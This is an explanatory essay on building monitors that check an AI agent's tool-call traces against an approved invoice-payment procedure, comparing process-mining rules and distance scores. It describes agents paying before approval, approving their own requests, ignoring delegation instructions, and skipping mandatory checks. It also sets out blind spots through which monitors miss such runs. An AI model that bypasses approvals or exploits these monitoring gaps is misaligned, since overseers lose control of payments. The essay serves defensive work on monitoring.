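# How much deviation from an approved procedure should an agent monitor tolerate?

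## What a monitor compares, and the ways a run can differ

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools over several steps. To pay a supplier, for instance, it might open an invoice, look up the matching order in a purchasing system and then instruct the bank. Companies that give such work to an agent usually already have an approved procedure for it. A monitor is a program or a model that compares what the agent did with that procedure and can raise an alarm or intervene. Some deviation is normal because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, an agent's behaviour varies between runs even on the same task. Whoever builds the monitor therefore has to decide which kinds of deviation to allow, and how much.

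### The record of a run

A monitor works from a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions in one run, with their arguments, results and times. In OpenAI's developer documentation, *Tracing*, the record of a tool call shows which tool the agent called, the arguments it sent (such as a payee and an amount), any result, the start and end times, the duration, and whether the call completed or failed. Records can overlap, so a trace doesn't always reduce to a single line of steps. OpenAI's worked example lasts 97 seconds and has ten tool calls and two helper agents active at the same time. OpenAI builds its traces only after each cycle of work has ended, which suits a monitor that reviews finished work, but a monitor meant to stop a payment would have to read the live events instead.

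Many traces hold less than this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, recommends recording the tool's name but makes the arguments and results optional, and warns that they may contain sensitive information. If a company leaves them out, its trace could show that a payment tool ran but not how much it paid or to whom.

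The monitor compares the trace with a reference procedure, which is the approved procedure in a form that a program can compare with a trace. If the approved procedure is a paragraph in a staff manual, someone must first turn it into a list of steps, a diagram or a set of rules. A step is one action at the level of detail the procedure uses, so several tool calls may make up one step. For example, if "check bank details" is one step in the procedure, then opening the supplier's file and comparing the account number are two tool calls within that step.

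The monitor needs the whole trace because many of the rules companies care about can't be checked one step at a time. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, each purchase passes its own check, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Approval rules also require the whole trace, because a payment looks the same by itself whether approval came before it, came after it or never came.

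People were making this comparison long before there were agents to monitor. Process mining is a family of techniques for studying how work gets done, using the event records from business software. Research on it dates to the late 1990s, according to van der Aalst's opening chapter of the *Process Mining Handbook* (2022). Conformance checking is the part of process mining that compares recorded runs with a process model. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes it as identifying where and how a run departs from the model. Most tools need only three things about each event: the case it belongs to (which invoice), the activity (which step) and the time. An agent's trace provides all three once someone has grouped its tool calls into steps. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to tool-using agents by treating each tool call as an event.

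### Paying an invoice

An agent that pays a company's supplier invoices might have an approved procedure with six steps: receive the invoice (R), match it to an order (M), check the supplier's bank details (B), get approval (A), pay (P) and log the payment (L). M and B may come in either order, since neither depends on the other's result. A must come before P. An ordinary run is R M B A P L.

*BPI Challenge 2019*, a process mining data set from a multinational maker of coatings and paints, covers 251,734 purchased items and about 1.6 million events, carried out by 607 human users and 20 automated ones. The required order of steps depends on the item. For some items the invoice has to follow the receipt of the goods. For others staff may enter the invoice first, but it stays blocked until the goods arrive. A further group needs no record of receipt. A sequence of events that is correct for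 one item can therefore break the rules for another. The six-step procedure is much simpler, but five runs of it are enough to cause trouble for a monitor.

| Run | Steps in the trace | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless swap | R B M A P L | The bank check comes before the match to an order |
| Pay first | R M B P A L | The payment comes before the approval |
| No approval | R M B P L | The approval is missing |
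| No log | R M B A P | The log entry is missing |
| Fast run | R M B A P L | The approval comes two seconds after the request |

A trace contains a deviation if it differs from every run the reference procedure allows. The harmless swap contains no deviation, because the procedure allows both orders. It would count as a deviation only if someone wrote the procedure as the single list R M B A P L, which is easy to do.

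The fast run has the right steps in the right order, and it breaks no rule unless the procedure has one about time. But two seconds is very little time for a person to open an invoice and think about it. Perhaps the approver is an automatic rule for small sums, which would make two seconds normal. Perhaps a manager clicked without reading, or the agent found a way to approve its own request. The sequence of steps is the same in each case.

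Pay first is more serious than a clerical slip because the approval came after the money had gone, when a manager could no longer stop the payment by refusing. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which deals with keeping agents to a company's workflow rules, makes the general point that a later check cannot undo a breach of procedure the agent has already committed.

### Distance and seriousness

A monitor has to determine how far each run departs from the procedure and whether the departure matters. A program can measure the departure using only the trace and the reference procedure. Whether it matters depends on what each step is for and what happens when that step goes wrong, and someone who knows the business has to supply that information.

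The no-log run and the no-approval run each lack one step out of six, so any measure that counts missing steps puts them at the same distance. A clerk can add the missing log entry the next morning from the bank statement, but a late approval can't stop the company from paying an invoice it shouldn't have paid. Counting changes of order or repeats has the same problem. Compared with the plain list R M B A P L, the harmless swap and pay first both exchange two neighbouring steps, but only pay first puts money at risk. An agent that looks up the order three times because the purchasing system keeps timing out has wasted a few seconds, while one that sends the payment three times may have paid the invoice three times.

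Nor does a distance of zero mean that all is well. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer whose rule sends any account with more than $250,000 of recent losses to a manager. The check runs while the file shows $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, nothing repeats the check, and the account goes through without the manager. Every step did its own job correctly. The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way if the amount changed between approval and payment: the steps would still read R M B A P L, and only the arguments of the two calls would give the change away. (With the arguments missing from the trace, nothing would.)

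The weight a deviation deserves also depends on where the procedure came from. Van der Aalst separates models that people write as a norm from models that software derives from past records to show the usual behaviour. A deviation from the first kind is unwanted behaviour, such as fraud or inefficiency, while a deviation from the second is just an exception. An approved procedure is a norm, so there is some reason to care about any departure from it. However, the procedure may be out of date or the trace incomplete, and Carmona, van Dongen and Weidlich, in the same handbook, mention both an outdated model and a faulty recording mechanism as reasons the two can differ. A trace without an A might come from a run in which the manager approved by telephone. That run would look the same in the trace as one with no approval, so it seems reasonable to raise an alarm without assuming that the agent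 misbehaved.

### Zero tolerance, or judging by the result

Two simple policies avoid weighing how serious a deviation is. One, zero tolerance, raises an alarm for every deviation. The other checks only the result and ignores the steps the agent took. The table assumes that the invoice was genuine and that the agent paid the right amount to the right account.

| Run | Zero tolerance, procedure as a single list | Zero tolerance, M and B in either order | Result only: did the supplier get the right sum? |
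|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swap | Alarm | Pass | Pass |
| Pay first | Alarm | Alarm | Pass |
| No approval | Alarm | Alarm | Pass |
| No log | Alarm | Alarm | Pass |
| Fast run | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Zero tolerance requires no threshold and no argument about which steps matter, and anyone who receives an alarm can see what caused it. It raises a false alarm on the harmless swap because the procedure is badly written, and rewriting the procedure fixes that without making the monitor more tolerant. But however well the procedure is written, the remaining alarms all carry the same weight. If the ledger software is unreliable and log entries often go missing, the people who read the alarms will mostly see missing log entries, with an occasional unapproved payment among them.

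Developers who test agents tend to advise against strict comparison for a different reason. Anthropic calls it "too rigid" to check for specific tool calls in a specific order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't foresee. It suggests that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to evaluating coding agents, also warns against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, where an unexpected path may be entirely correct.

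This is sensible advice for tests during development, where rejecting a good run produces a misleading score. It applies less well to an agent that moves money, and neither company recommends ignoring the steps entirely. Google suggests a looser check instead, such as using a language model to judge whether the chosen steps solved the problem safely. Anthropic's example test for a refund agent checks that the refund went through and that the agent made a list of required tool calls, including identity verification.

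Judging a run by its result means nobody has to write the procedure in a form a program can use, and it leaves the agent free to find a better route. Anthropic defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment, so a flight-booking agent passes if the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent told the customer. For the invoice agent, the obvious equivalent is whether the supplier was paid the right amount, and all the runs pass that test.

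A stricter definition of the result helps only partly. If the company adds the ledger to what it checks, only the no-log run fails, so the monitor flags the missing ledger entry but accepts the unapproved payment. If the company also requires an approval on file, the no-approval run fails too. The pay-first run still passes, because its approval is on file by the time the run ends. To catch it, the monitor has to check whether the approval came before the payment, which means judging the route again.

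The weakness is familiar from tests of agents. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task by breaking mandatory rules. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes final responses that look acceptable although the agent skipped the check that would have justified them. The instructions for the judging model in *trajectory-judge* (2026) state that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure". One of the faults they list is a refund that an agent issues without confirming that the customer is eligible, which is close to the no-approval run.

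The fast run passes under every policy in the table because its steps are in order and the supplier was paid. The only sign that nobody may have read the invoice is that two timestamps are just two seconds apart, and a monitor that compares only steps and results doesn't check timestamps.

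## Writing the approved procedure so that a program can check it

Writing the invoice procedure as the single list R M B A P L causes a false alarm on the harmless swap, but the procedure can be written in other forms. The form determines which runs count as deviations before anyone sets a threshold or a penalty.

### Four ways to write the invoice procedure

A fixed list of steps is the easiest reference to write. A program compares the trace with R M B A P L position by position and treats any difference as a deviation. This approach suits a procedure whose steps have only one acceptable order.

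A set of accepted lists prevents the false alarm. The invoice procedure needs only two, R M B A P L and R B M A P L, but the set grows quickly as more steps are independent. Rozinat and van der Aalst point out in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior* that five parallel steps have 120 possible orders and eight have 40,320. If the company adds a tax check, a sanctions check and a duplicate check alongside M and B, someone has to maintain 120 lists.

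A Petri net holds the same information in a diagram, with boxes for steps, circles called places, and arrows between them. Tokens in the places mark how far the run has got. A step can happen once every place with an arrow into it holds a token. It then removes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place its outgoing arrows lead to. In the invoice net, R produces two tokens, one for M and one for B. A needs a token from each of them, so approval can happen only after both checks have finished, in either order. A produces the token that P needs, and P produces the one that L needs. The three extra checks would add three boxes to the diagram instead of 118 lists. In the pay-first run, the payment happens while the place before P is still empty, and in the no-log run, a token remains in the place before L when the trace ends.

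Lists and nets describe complete runs. The alternative is to write down only the rules a run must obey and to allow everything else. DECLARE, a language for doing this, has ready-made templates that a user fills in with steps. van Dongen, De Smedt and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models*, define the common ones, including these:

| Template | Meaning for an invoice |
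|---|---|
| Precedence(A, P) | Whenever a payment happens, an approval has happened before it |
| AlternatePrecedence(A, P) | Each payment needs a new approval of its own |
| Response(P, L) | After every payment, a log entry follows at some point |
| Absence(P, 1) | The agent pays at most once |
| NotSuccession(W, P) | No payment comes after the supplier withdraws the invoice (W) |

Similar templates can give different results for the same run. The run R M B A P P P L, with one approval and three payments, satisfies Precedence(A, P) because an approval came before each payment, but AlternatePrecedence(A, P) rejects it at the second payment.

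A program can check these rules because each template has an exact definition. Van Dongen and colleagues use regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Precedence(A, P) is `[^P]*(A.*P)*[^P]*`, which matches any steps except P, then zero or more stretches that start with A and end with P, then any steps except P. R M B A P L fits the pattern and R M B P A L doesn't. Temporal logic, a logic for statements about before, after and until, can express the same rule as "no P until A", and Response(P, L) as "always, if P, then eventually L". In the standard version, runs never end, so "eventually" has no deadline. Process mining uses a version for finite traces, where a payment breaks the rule if the run ends without a log entry for it.

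Separating temporary from permanent violations helps a monitor that watches runs live. After the payment in an ordinary run, Response(P, L) is temporarily violated until the agent writes the log entry, so the monitor should wait. A payment without prior approval violates Precedence(A, P) permanently, so there is no reason to wait. At that point the pay-first and no-approval runs are both R M B P, and the monitor can't tell them apart until the late approval arrives or the run ends.

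The five runs come out as follows:

| Run | One list | Two lists, or the Petri net | Only the rule Precedence(A, P) | Precedence(A, P) and Response(P, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swap | Deviation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay first | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation |
| No approval | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation |
| No log | Deviation | Deviation | Allowed | Deviation |
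| Fast run | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Rules allow whatever they don't mention. Suppose the agent edits the supplier's bank details between B and P. The lists and the net don't include that step, so they treat the run as a deviation, but both rules in the table accept it. However, lists and nets also reject harmless extra steps. Van Dongen and colleagues combine a net for the main sequence with rules for events that can come at any stage, such as a customer cancelling an order, which would clutter a net with extra routes. A supplier withdrawing an invoice is a similar case.

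A reference can also be too loose, and good runs never reveal this. Rozinat and van der Aalst tested a model of a supplier's ordering service with thirteen message sequences, five acceptable and eight not. The model accepted all five good sequences, but it also accepted a bad one in which the supplier answered the original order after the customer had asked to change it. The builder of an invoice monitor can run the same test with one sequence that pays first and another that skips approval, and add a rule if the reference accepts either.

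### From tool calls to steps

All of these forms are about steps, but a trace contains tool calls, so someone has to write a mapping from one to the other. An ordinary run of the invoice agent might look like this:

| Tool call | Result | Step |
|---|---|---|
| open_invoice | Opened | R |
| find_order | Timed out | None |
| find_order | Matched | M |
| search_email | Three messages | None |
| get_supplier | Record found | Part of B |
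| compare_account | Same account | B complete |
| request_approval | Sent | None yet |
| approval_status | Approved | A |
| send_payment | Accepted | P |
| write_ledger | Saved | L |

This example has ten calls but only six steps, so a monitor that treated each call as a step would report several deviations in a good run.

The repeated find_order is a retry. The mapping can ignore a failed call that only reads data if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. It shouldn't ignore a failed send_payment, because a payment that timed out may still have gone through.

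Read-only calls such as search_email change nothing, but a mapping that drops them all would remove B from every run, because the bank check consists entirely of reads. It is safer to list the particular lookups to ignore. Rozinat and van der Aalst remove every event that matches no step before they start, and note that this can cause problems when people may add steps to a case. With an agent, it could hide the call that edits the bank details, so a call to any tool that the mapping doesn't cover should go to a person.

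Each step also needs a definition of when it is complete. If the approval step counts as complete when the agent sends the request, an agent that asks for approval and pays without waiting for the answer will seem to have followed the procedure.

Renaming a tool causes many false deviations. If an update changes send_payment to create_transfer, every later run seems to lack a payment. Rozinat and van der Aalst define two measures that would show this. Log coverage is the share of recorded events that match some step in the model, and model coverage is the share of the model's steps that appear in the log. When the payment step disappears from all runs on the same afternoon, a renamed tool is a much more likely cause than an agent that has stopped making payments.

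One name can also stand for two different steps. *Process Mining for Trauma Resuscitation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes emergency teams that check a patient's eyes twice, first for signs of neurological damage and later for eye injuries. The record has the same kind of entry for both. An invoice agent's get_supplier call could likewise belong to M or to B, and the mapping may have to depend on the call's arguments or the neighbouring calls.

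### Recording how binding each step is

Even with a good mapping, nothing in the reference marks a missing approval as more serious than a missing log entry. The people who write the procedure can mark the difference with three words that *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item, but only after weighing the full implications. MAY marks an optional item. MUST NOT and SHOULD NOT are the corresponding prohibitions.

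Some companies already write agent procedures this way. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* describes a format that began inside Amazon, where teams now use thousands of these procedures, and in which each step carries such words. In one of them, the agent MUST confirm that a folder exists before it analyses the code inside. The words are instructions to the agent there, but a monitor can use the same labels. For the invoice procedure they might be:

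| Requirement | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval comes before payment | MUST | A refusal can't stop a payment that has already gone |
| Bank check comes before payment | MUST | Money sent to the wrong account is hard to recover |
| Match to an order comes before payment | SHOULD | Some bills, such as electricity, have no order |
| Log entry follows payment | SHOULD | A clerk can add it later from the bank statement |
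| Look up the supplier's earlier invoices | MAY | Sometimes useful, never necessary |

A MUST becomes a mandatory rule, so breaking it raises an alarm regardless of the rest of the trace. Only the no-approval run, not the no-log run, now breaks a mandatory rule, although neither has a score yet.

Writers can easily mark everything MUST, which would bring back zero tolerance. Bradner says to use these words sparingly, where systems need them to work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm, and not to impose a particular method. By that standard, "check the bank details" can be a MUST, but "check them with the get_supplier tool" can't. The column of reasons follows Bradner's advice to spell out the security implications of ignoring a requirement.

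### Generating checks from a written policy

A company with a fifty-page purchasing manual may not want to write all these checks by hand. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn manuals into checks, and a second description of the same rules to catch the model's mistakes. Its checks were meant for testing agents, but translating a manual into checks for a monitor is just as difficult.

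The model first reads a few related passages and invents a concrete task, such as a request for a computer screen that the warehouse has in stock. It then writes checks for that task, which specify calls that must appear in the trace, calls that must not, and the order of certain calls. Separately, it writes a world model from the same passages, which gives the conditions that must hold before each tool is called and what the call changes. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, then looks for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model disagree.

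In the screen example, the world model allows a purchase order only if the item is out of stock. If no check forbids ordering an item that is in stock, the solver can find a trace that does this and passes every check but violates the world model. A language model then decides whether the checks or the world model is wrong and proposes a repair, and the search repeats for up to five rounds. A reverse search looks for traces that the world model allows but exactly one check rejects, since that check may be too strict. People can review whatever remains unresolved.

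The checks also separate two meanings of "payment after approval". *After* requires any payment to come after an approval, while *follows* also requires both to happen. A monitor for invoices needs *after*, because *follows* would flag an agent that spots a duplicate invoice and stops without paying.

The system generated 703 test cases in six domains, and 285 of them (41%) made it into the final set. That set included 57 of the 80 cases for an airline's rules and 43 of the 164 for a 16,644-word manual on cabin safety. Anand and colleagues read every case that the solver had passed and removed a few, some because a check required an exact string as an argument. They found no case in which the model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the world model. However, one model wrote both from the same text, so an ambiguous sentence could still cause the same error in each. When they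 ran six models on the tasks, none complied very reliably, and 76% of the 10,895 failed checks came from missing calls.

The yield matters more for a monitor than for a set of tests. A test builder can discard unresolved cases, but a company still needs its rule about bank details when the solver finds a conflict. The checks are also written for one task with known facts, such as that a screen is in stock, while a monitor needs rules that cover new invoices. The world model looks more useful for this. It could include the condition that send_payment requires an approval for the same amount, which would catch an invoice whose amount changed after the manager approved it.

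### Learning the procedure from past runs

Process discovery is the part of process mining in which a program builds a model from past traces. This saves a lot of writing, and some researchers use the resulting model directly as a standard. *Conformance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring for Early Detection of Sepsis Deterioration* derives its "normative" pathway for sepsis care from the complete set of patient records, then measures patients' care against it. If clinicians often made the same mistake in the recorded care, that mistake could become part of the standard.

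Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, show how that could happen with agents. They gave a small team of agents the same calculation 290 times. A manager agent was instructed to delegate the arithmetic and never call the tools itself, but in most runs it called them anyway. A monitor that used the most common route as its reference would accept this breach and flag the runs in which the manager followed its instructions.

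Fournier and colleagues could see the breach because they labelled each event with both the agent and the tool. If they had recorded only the tool name, an addition by the manager would have looked like any other addition. An invoice monitor must also record who gave the approval, in case the agent approved its own request.

Rare but legitimate routes cause the opposite problem. If a route occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that it never appears in n runs is (1 − p)^n, and Fournier and colleagues want that chance below 5%. A route that one run in a hundred takes needs 299 runs, slightly more than their 290, and a route that one invoice in a thousand takes needs about 3,000. With fewer runs, the discovered reference may well lack the route, in which case the monitor will flag it when it occurs.

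A close match with past records does not show that a discovered model is right, either. *Leveraging Data Quality to Better Prepare for Process Mining* describes a model discovered from patient-transfer records in Queensland that reached 98.7% fitness, a score for how well runs match a model. Yet the model showed some steps as parallel where the expert on the service expected a sequence, a discrepancy that only someone who knew the work could have noticed.

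Discovery is safer when used to question a procedure that people have written. Yang and colleagues compared a discovered model of trauma care with one that medical experts wrote, and found three discrepancies between the experts' model and actual practice. They analysed these discrepancies and used them to repair the experts' model.

### Gaps in the written procedure

Those three discrepancies were a small part of the problem. *An approach to automatic process deviation detection in a time-critical clinical process* (Yang and Sarcevic, 2018) compared 24 recorded resuscitations of injured children with the experts' workflow. The program flagged 573 deviations among 1,099 activities, but only 27% of them, about 155, were true deviations. The rest were false alarms caused by gaps in the model, errors in coding the videos and limits of the algorithm.

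An earlier stage of the project gives a fuller breakdown. Yang, in *Automatic Workflow Capture and Analysis for Improving Trauma Resuscitation Outcomes*, reports how medical experts sorted the deviations from 39 resuscitations:

| Cause | Deviations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error that risked harm to the patient | 261 | 24% |
| Acceptable practice | 511 | 48% |
| Problem in the experts' model | 108 | 10% |
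| Disagreement between the people coding the videos | 105 | 10% |
| Problem in the algorithm | 82 | 8% |

(The causes add up to 1,067, although Yang gives the total as 1,030 events.) On a narrow count, gaps in the model caused one case in ten. But the acceptable practices included repeated chest inspections, which a model that allowed repeats wouldn't have flagged. If those count as gaps too, the share rises to 58%.

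After Yang and Sarcevic corrected the model, the coding and the algorithm, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 95.2% on 20 further resuscitations.

An invoice procedure should have fewer legitimate variations than emergency care, where each injury is different, but office work also departs from its written procedures. Rozinat and van der Aalst examined four processes at a Dutch town hall, where a workflow system was supposed to make staff follow a model of each process. Only one process had no deviations. For building permits, 80% of 407 cases complied, and the deviations occurred mainly because a configuration error let one step start too early. For one type of complaint, 51% of 35 cases complied. Staff sometimes needed to reopen a finished case, which the model didn't allow, so an administrator changed those cases by hand.

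Someone had to talk to the staff to learn that the permit deviations came from a faulty system and the complaint deviations from a missing route. It therefore seems sensible to run a new reference on a sample of past traces and have someone with authority over the procedure sort the alarms before anyone relies on them. If the sample shows that the agent often pays first when a supplier threatens to stop deliveries, the finance director may decide to create an urgent route, but the monitor's builder shouldn't add one just to reduce alarms.

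## Measuring distance from a list of steps

Once a company has written down its invoice procedure, a monitor can measure how far each run departs from it. The simplest measures compare the trace with a single list, R M B A P L, using only which steps occurred and in what order. By all four of the common measures below, the run with no approval is at least as close to the list as the run with the harmless swap.

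### Four scores worked out by hand

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The no-approval run, R M B P L, needs one insertion to become the approved list, so its distance is 1. The pay-first run needs two edits, because moving a step means deleting it in one place and inserting it in another.

For longer runs, a program fills in a grid. Each cell holds the distance between the first few steps of the list (down the side) and the first few steps of the run (along the top). Its value is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1, the cell to the left plus 1, and the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two newest steps differ. The pay-first run and the list share R M B at the start and L at the end, so the grid only has to cover the middle:

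| | Nothing | P | P A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A P | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, 2. *CostBench* (2025) and *GRAFT* (2026), two tests of agents, use this measure to compare an agent's sequence of tools with a reference sequence, and divide the distance by the length of the longer sequence.

A variant called Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts swapping two neighbouring steps as one edit. *Predictive Business Process Monitoring with LSTM Neural Networks* (2016) uses it because the order of two parallel steps is often irrelevant, and *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (2025) still uses it. With this measure, the harmless swap and paying first both have a distance of 1, so the distance doesn't distinguish them.

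Pair F1 compares the consecutive pairs of steps in the list with those in the run. The list has five pairs: RM, MB, BA, AP and PL. Recall is the share of these that appear in the run, precision is the share of the run's pairs that appear in the list, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The no-approval run has the pairs RM, MB, BP and PL, three of which are in the list. Its recall is 3/5 and its precision 3/4, so its F1 is 0.67. The harmless swap keeps only AP and PL, and the pay-first run keeps only RM and MB, so both score 0.40. *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) applies this score to payment agents.

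Kendall's tau uses every pair of steps that the run and the list have in common, adjacent or not. It subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and divides by the total number of pairs, which gives 1 for the same order and −1 for a complete reversal. Six steps make 15 pairs, and swapping two adjacent steps puts one pair in the wrong order, so both swaps score (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. The no-approval run shares five steps with the list, and all ten pairs of those steps are in the right order, so it scores 1.

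| Run | Edit distance | Edit distance, swap as one edit | Pair F1 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swap | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Pay first | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| No approval | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| No log | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Fast run | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(Low distances are good, as are high values of F1 and tau.)

The no-approval run scores well because omitting a step changes a sequence less than moving one. Skipping A takes one edit and breaks two consecutive pairs, while either swap takes two edits and breaks three pairs. Kendall's tau ignores steps that appear in only one sequence, so it doesn't register the missing approval. *SkillGraph* (2026), which scores recommended sequences of tools, calls tau "invariant to set errors" and measures the choice of tools separately. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) tests how seven metrics, including tau, respond to different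 levels of damage.

The two swaps get identical scores because these measures treat steps as interchangeable labels and don't account for the fact that P depends on A, while M and B are independent. Lowering the penalty for a swap changes both scores equally, so no threshold on any of these scores could allow the harmless swap and block the pay-first run.

The distance also depends on how wrong arguments are counted. *AgentLTL* assigns a penalty of 0.5 when the agent calls the right tool with the wrong arguments and 1 for a missing, extra or different call. Sending money to the wrong account therefore gets half the penalty of omitting a log entry, unless someone sets a separate penalty for each step.

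### CORE's automaton and five measures

*CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) combines edit distance with measures that use more information about the task. It describes each task as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which action leads from one state to another. An invoice automaton would start in a state that allows only R. After R it would allow M or B, after both it would allow A, and so on until L leads to the final state. If no rule covers an action in the current state, the program records a "harmful" call and leaves the state unchanged. By this definition, paying before approval is harmful, and so is writing the log entry before payment, even if it does no damage.

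Before comparing sequences, the program removes allowed calls that don't change the state, such as repeated lookups, so an agent isn't penalized for looking up the order three times. This step could also remove required checks. Michelakis and colleagues class read-only calls as leaving the state unchanged, yet their model path for a farm robot includes a scan. The scan can stay in the path only if the automaton has a state recording that it happened. An invoice automaton would likewise need a state for "bank details checked" to keep B.

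The first measure, path correctness, is one minus a normalised edit distance:

2D / (|x| + |y| + D)

D is the edit distance between the cleaned run and an accepted list, and |x| and |y| are their lengths. For pay first, the formula gives 4/14, so path correctness is 0.71. For no approval, it gives 2/12, so path correctness is 0.83. When a task has several accepted lists, the program keeps the highest score. Fisman, Grogin and Margalit (2022) point out in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* that two sequences of equal length with nothing in common reach a distance of only 2/3, so six steps that have nothing to do with invoices would still score 0.33.

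The second measure is a weighted average of path correctness and Kendall's tau, with tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights are equal by default. The harmful-call rate is the share of calls in the cleaned run that the automaton doesn't allow.

Prefix criticality gives extra weight to early errors because they can invalidate later steps. The first call has weight 1, the second β, the third β², and so on, for some β between 0 and 1. The score is one minus the harmful calls' share of the total weight. With β = 0.5, each call counts half as much as the one before it.

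Efficiency is the length of an accepted list divided by the number of calls the agent made, including harmless repeats. If the accepted lists differ in length, the program uses the longest one that is no longer than the run. If the run is shorter than every accepted list, efficiency is undefined.

For the invoice runs, assuming one call per step, both accepted orders and β = 0.5, the measures come out like this:

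| Run | Path correctness | Composite with tau | Harmful-call rate | Prefix criticality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pay first | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| No approval | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Undefined |
| No log | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| Fast run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The harmful-call rate is the most useful column for this procedure. It is zero for the harmless swap and highest for the two runs that paid without prior approval, because the automaton contains the rule that A must come before P. It is also zero for the no-log run, because an agent that stops early never makes the call that would break a rule.

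Prefix criticality seems badly suited to invoices, where the most dangerous step comes near the end. An agent that writes a log entry first and then follows the procedure perfectly scores 0.50, far below the 0.92 for paying before approval. Efficiency can also mislead, because an agent that skips the approval but makes one unnecessary lookup has made six calls and so scores a perfect 1.

Leaving the state unchanged after a harmful call makes sense if the system refuses the call, but works badly if the payment goes through. Suppose the agent pays, gets approval and then pays again (R M B P A P L). The automaton ignores the first payment and accepts the second, which gives a harmful-call rate of 1/7, or 0.14, and a path correctness of 0.86. The company has now paid the invoice twice, yet both scores are better than those for pay first.

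Michelakis and colleagues also propose a more lenient version of path correctness, called harm-local refinement. The program deletes each harmful call or replaces it with a read-only call that the automaton allows at that point. It then completes the repaired sequence from an accepted list where it can, and uses the results as extra references. In their example, the run A B X C, where X is harmful, scores 0.75 against the accepted list A B C but 0.778 against the repaired A B B C, because one edit counts for less when the reference is longer. The same method would raise the score of pay first from 0.714 to 0.733 if the agent was allowed to look up the supplier when it paid.

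### What the CORE experiments found

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight language models in 14 simulated settings, including robot control, file management, legal compliance and bank transactions. Each setting had about ten tasks, and people checked the automaton for every task. For comparison, the researchers also applied two checks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an established test of tool use. One verifies that the final state is right, and the other that the run contains the calls needed to produce the requested response.

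The legal compliance tasks show the largest disagreement. Every run ended in the right state, but path correctness averaged 0.41, with 3.1 harmful calls per run. One task required the agent to check whether the terms of service had a rule against fraud and, if so, to enforce it. The agent enforced the rule without checking. The rule happened to be there, so the final state was correct, but path correctness was 0.50.

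In another task, a robot arm had to unlock its safety catch, move, open its gripper and pick up a box. The agent skipped opening the gripper, one of six expected calls, and got a path correctness of 0.833 and a composite score of 0.917. The invoice run without approval gets the same scores, because it also lacks one step in six. In a third example, the agent sent the same urgent message three times. The automaton counted two harmful calls, and efficiency was 1/3.

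Four of the eight models illustrate how the measures can pull apart:

| Model | Average run length | Harmful calls per run | Path correctness | Passed the response check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.3 | 1.39 | 0.81 | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 4.13 | 0.46 | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 15.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B usually made the calls needed for a response, but it also made many disallowed calls that the response check missed. Qwen2.5-0.5B had the fewest harmful calls of all eight models and a higher path correctness than Qwen2.5-7B, mainly because it tended to stop early, after about two calls. A monitor that relied on either harmful calls or path correctness would give better scores to an agent that does very little.

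Bank transactions, the setting closest to the invoice agent, had the highest path correctness (0.83) but still averaged 1.25 harmful calls per run. A company that saw only the path correctness score could easily think its payments were being handled properly.

These results give good reason not to rely on the final state alone. They don't show that path scores rank runs by seriousness, because nobody independently judged how much damage each run would have done. The models were mostly small, and newer systems have long overtaken them, but that matters less for comparing scores than for comparing agents. Michelakis and colleagues recommend reporting the five measures side by side instead of merging them. They also acknowledge that the automaton can't represent fine-grained timing, so the fast run gets perfect scores.

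### Taking the best match over several lists

Comparing the run with both accepted lists and keeping the better score raises the harmless swap's path correctness from 0.71 to 1. The pay-first run stays at 0.71 because P comes before A in neither list.

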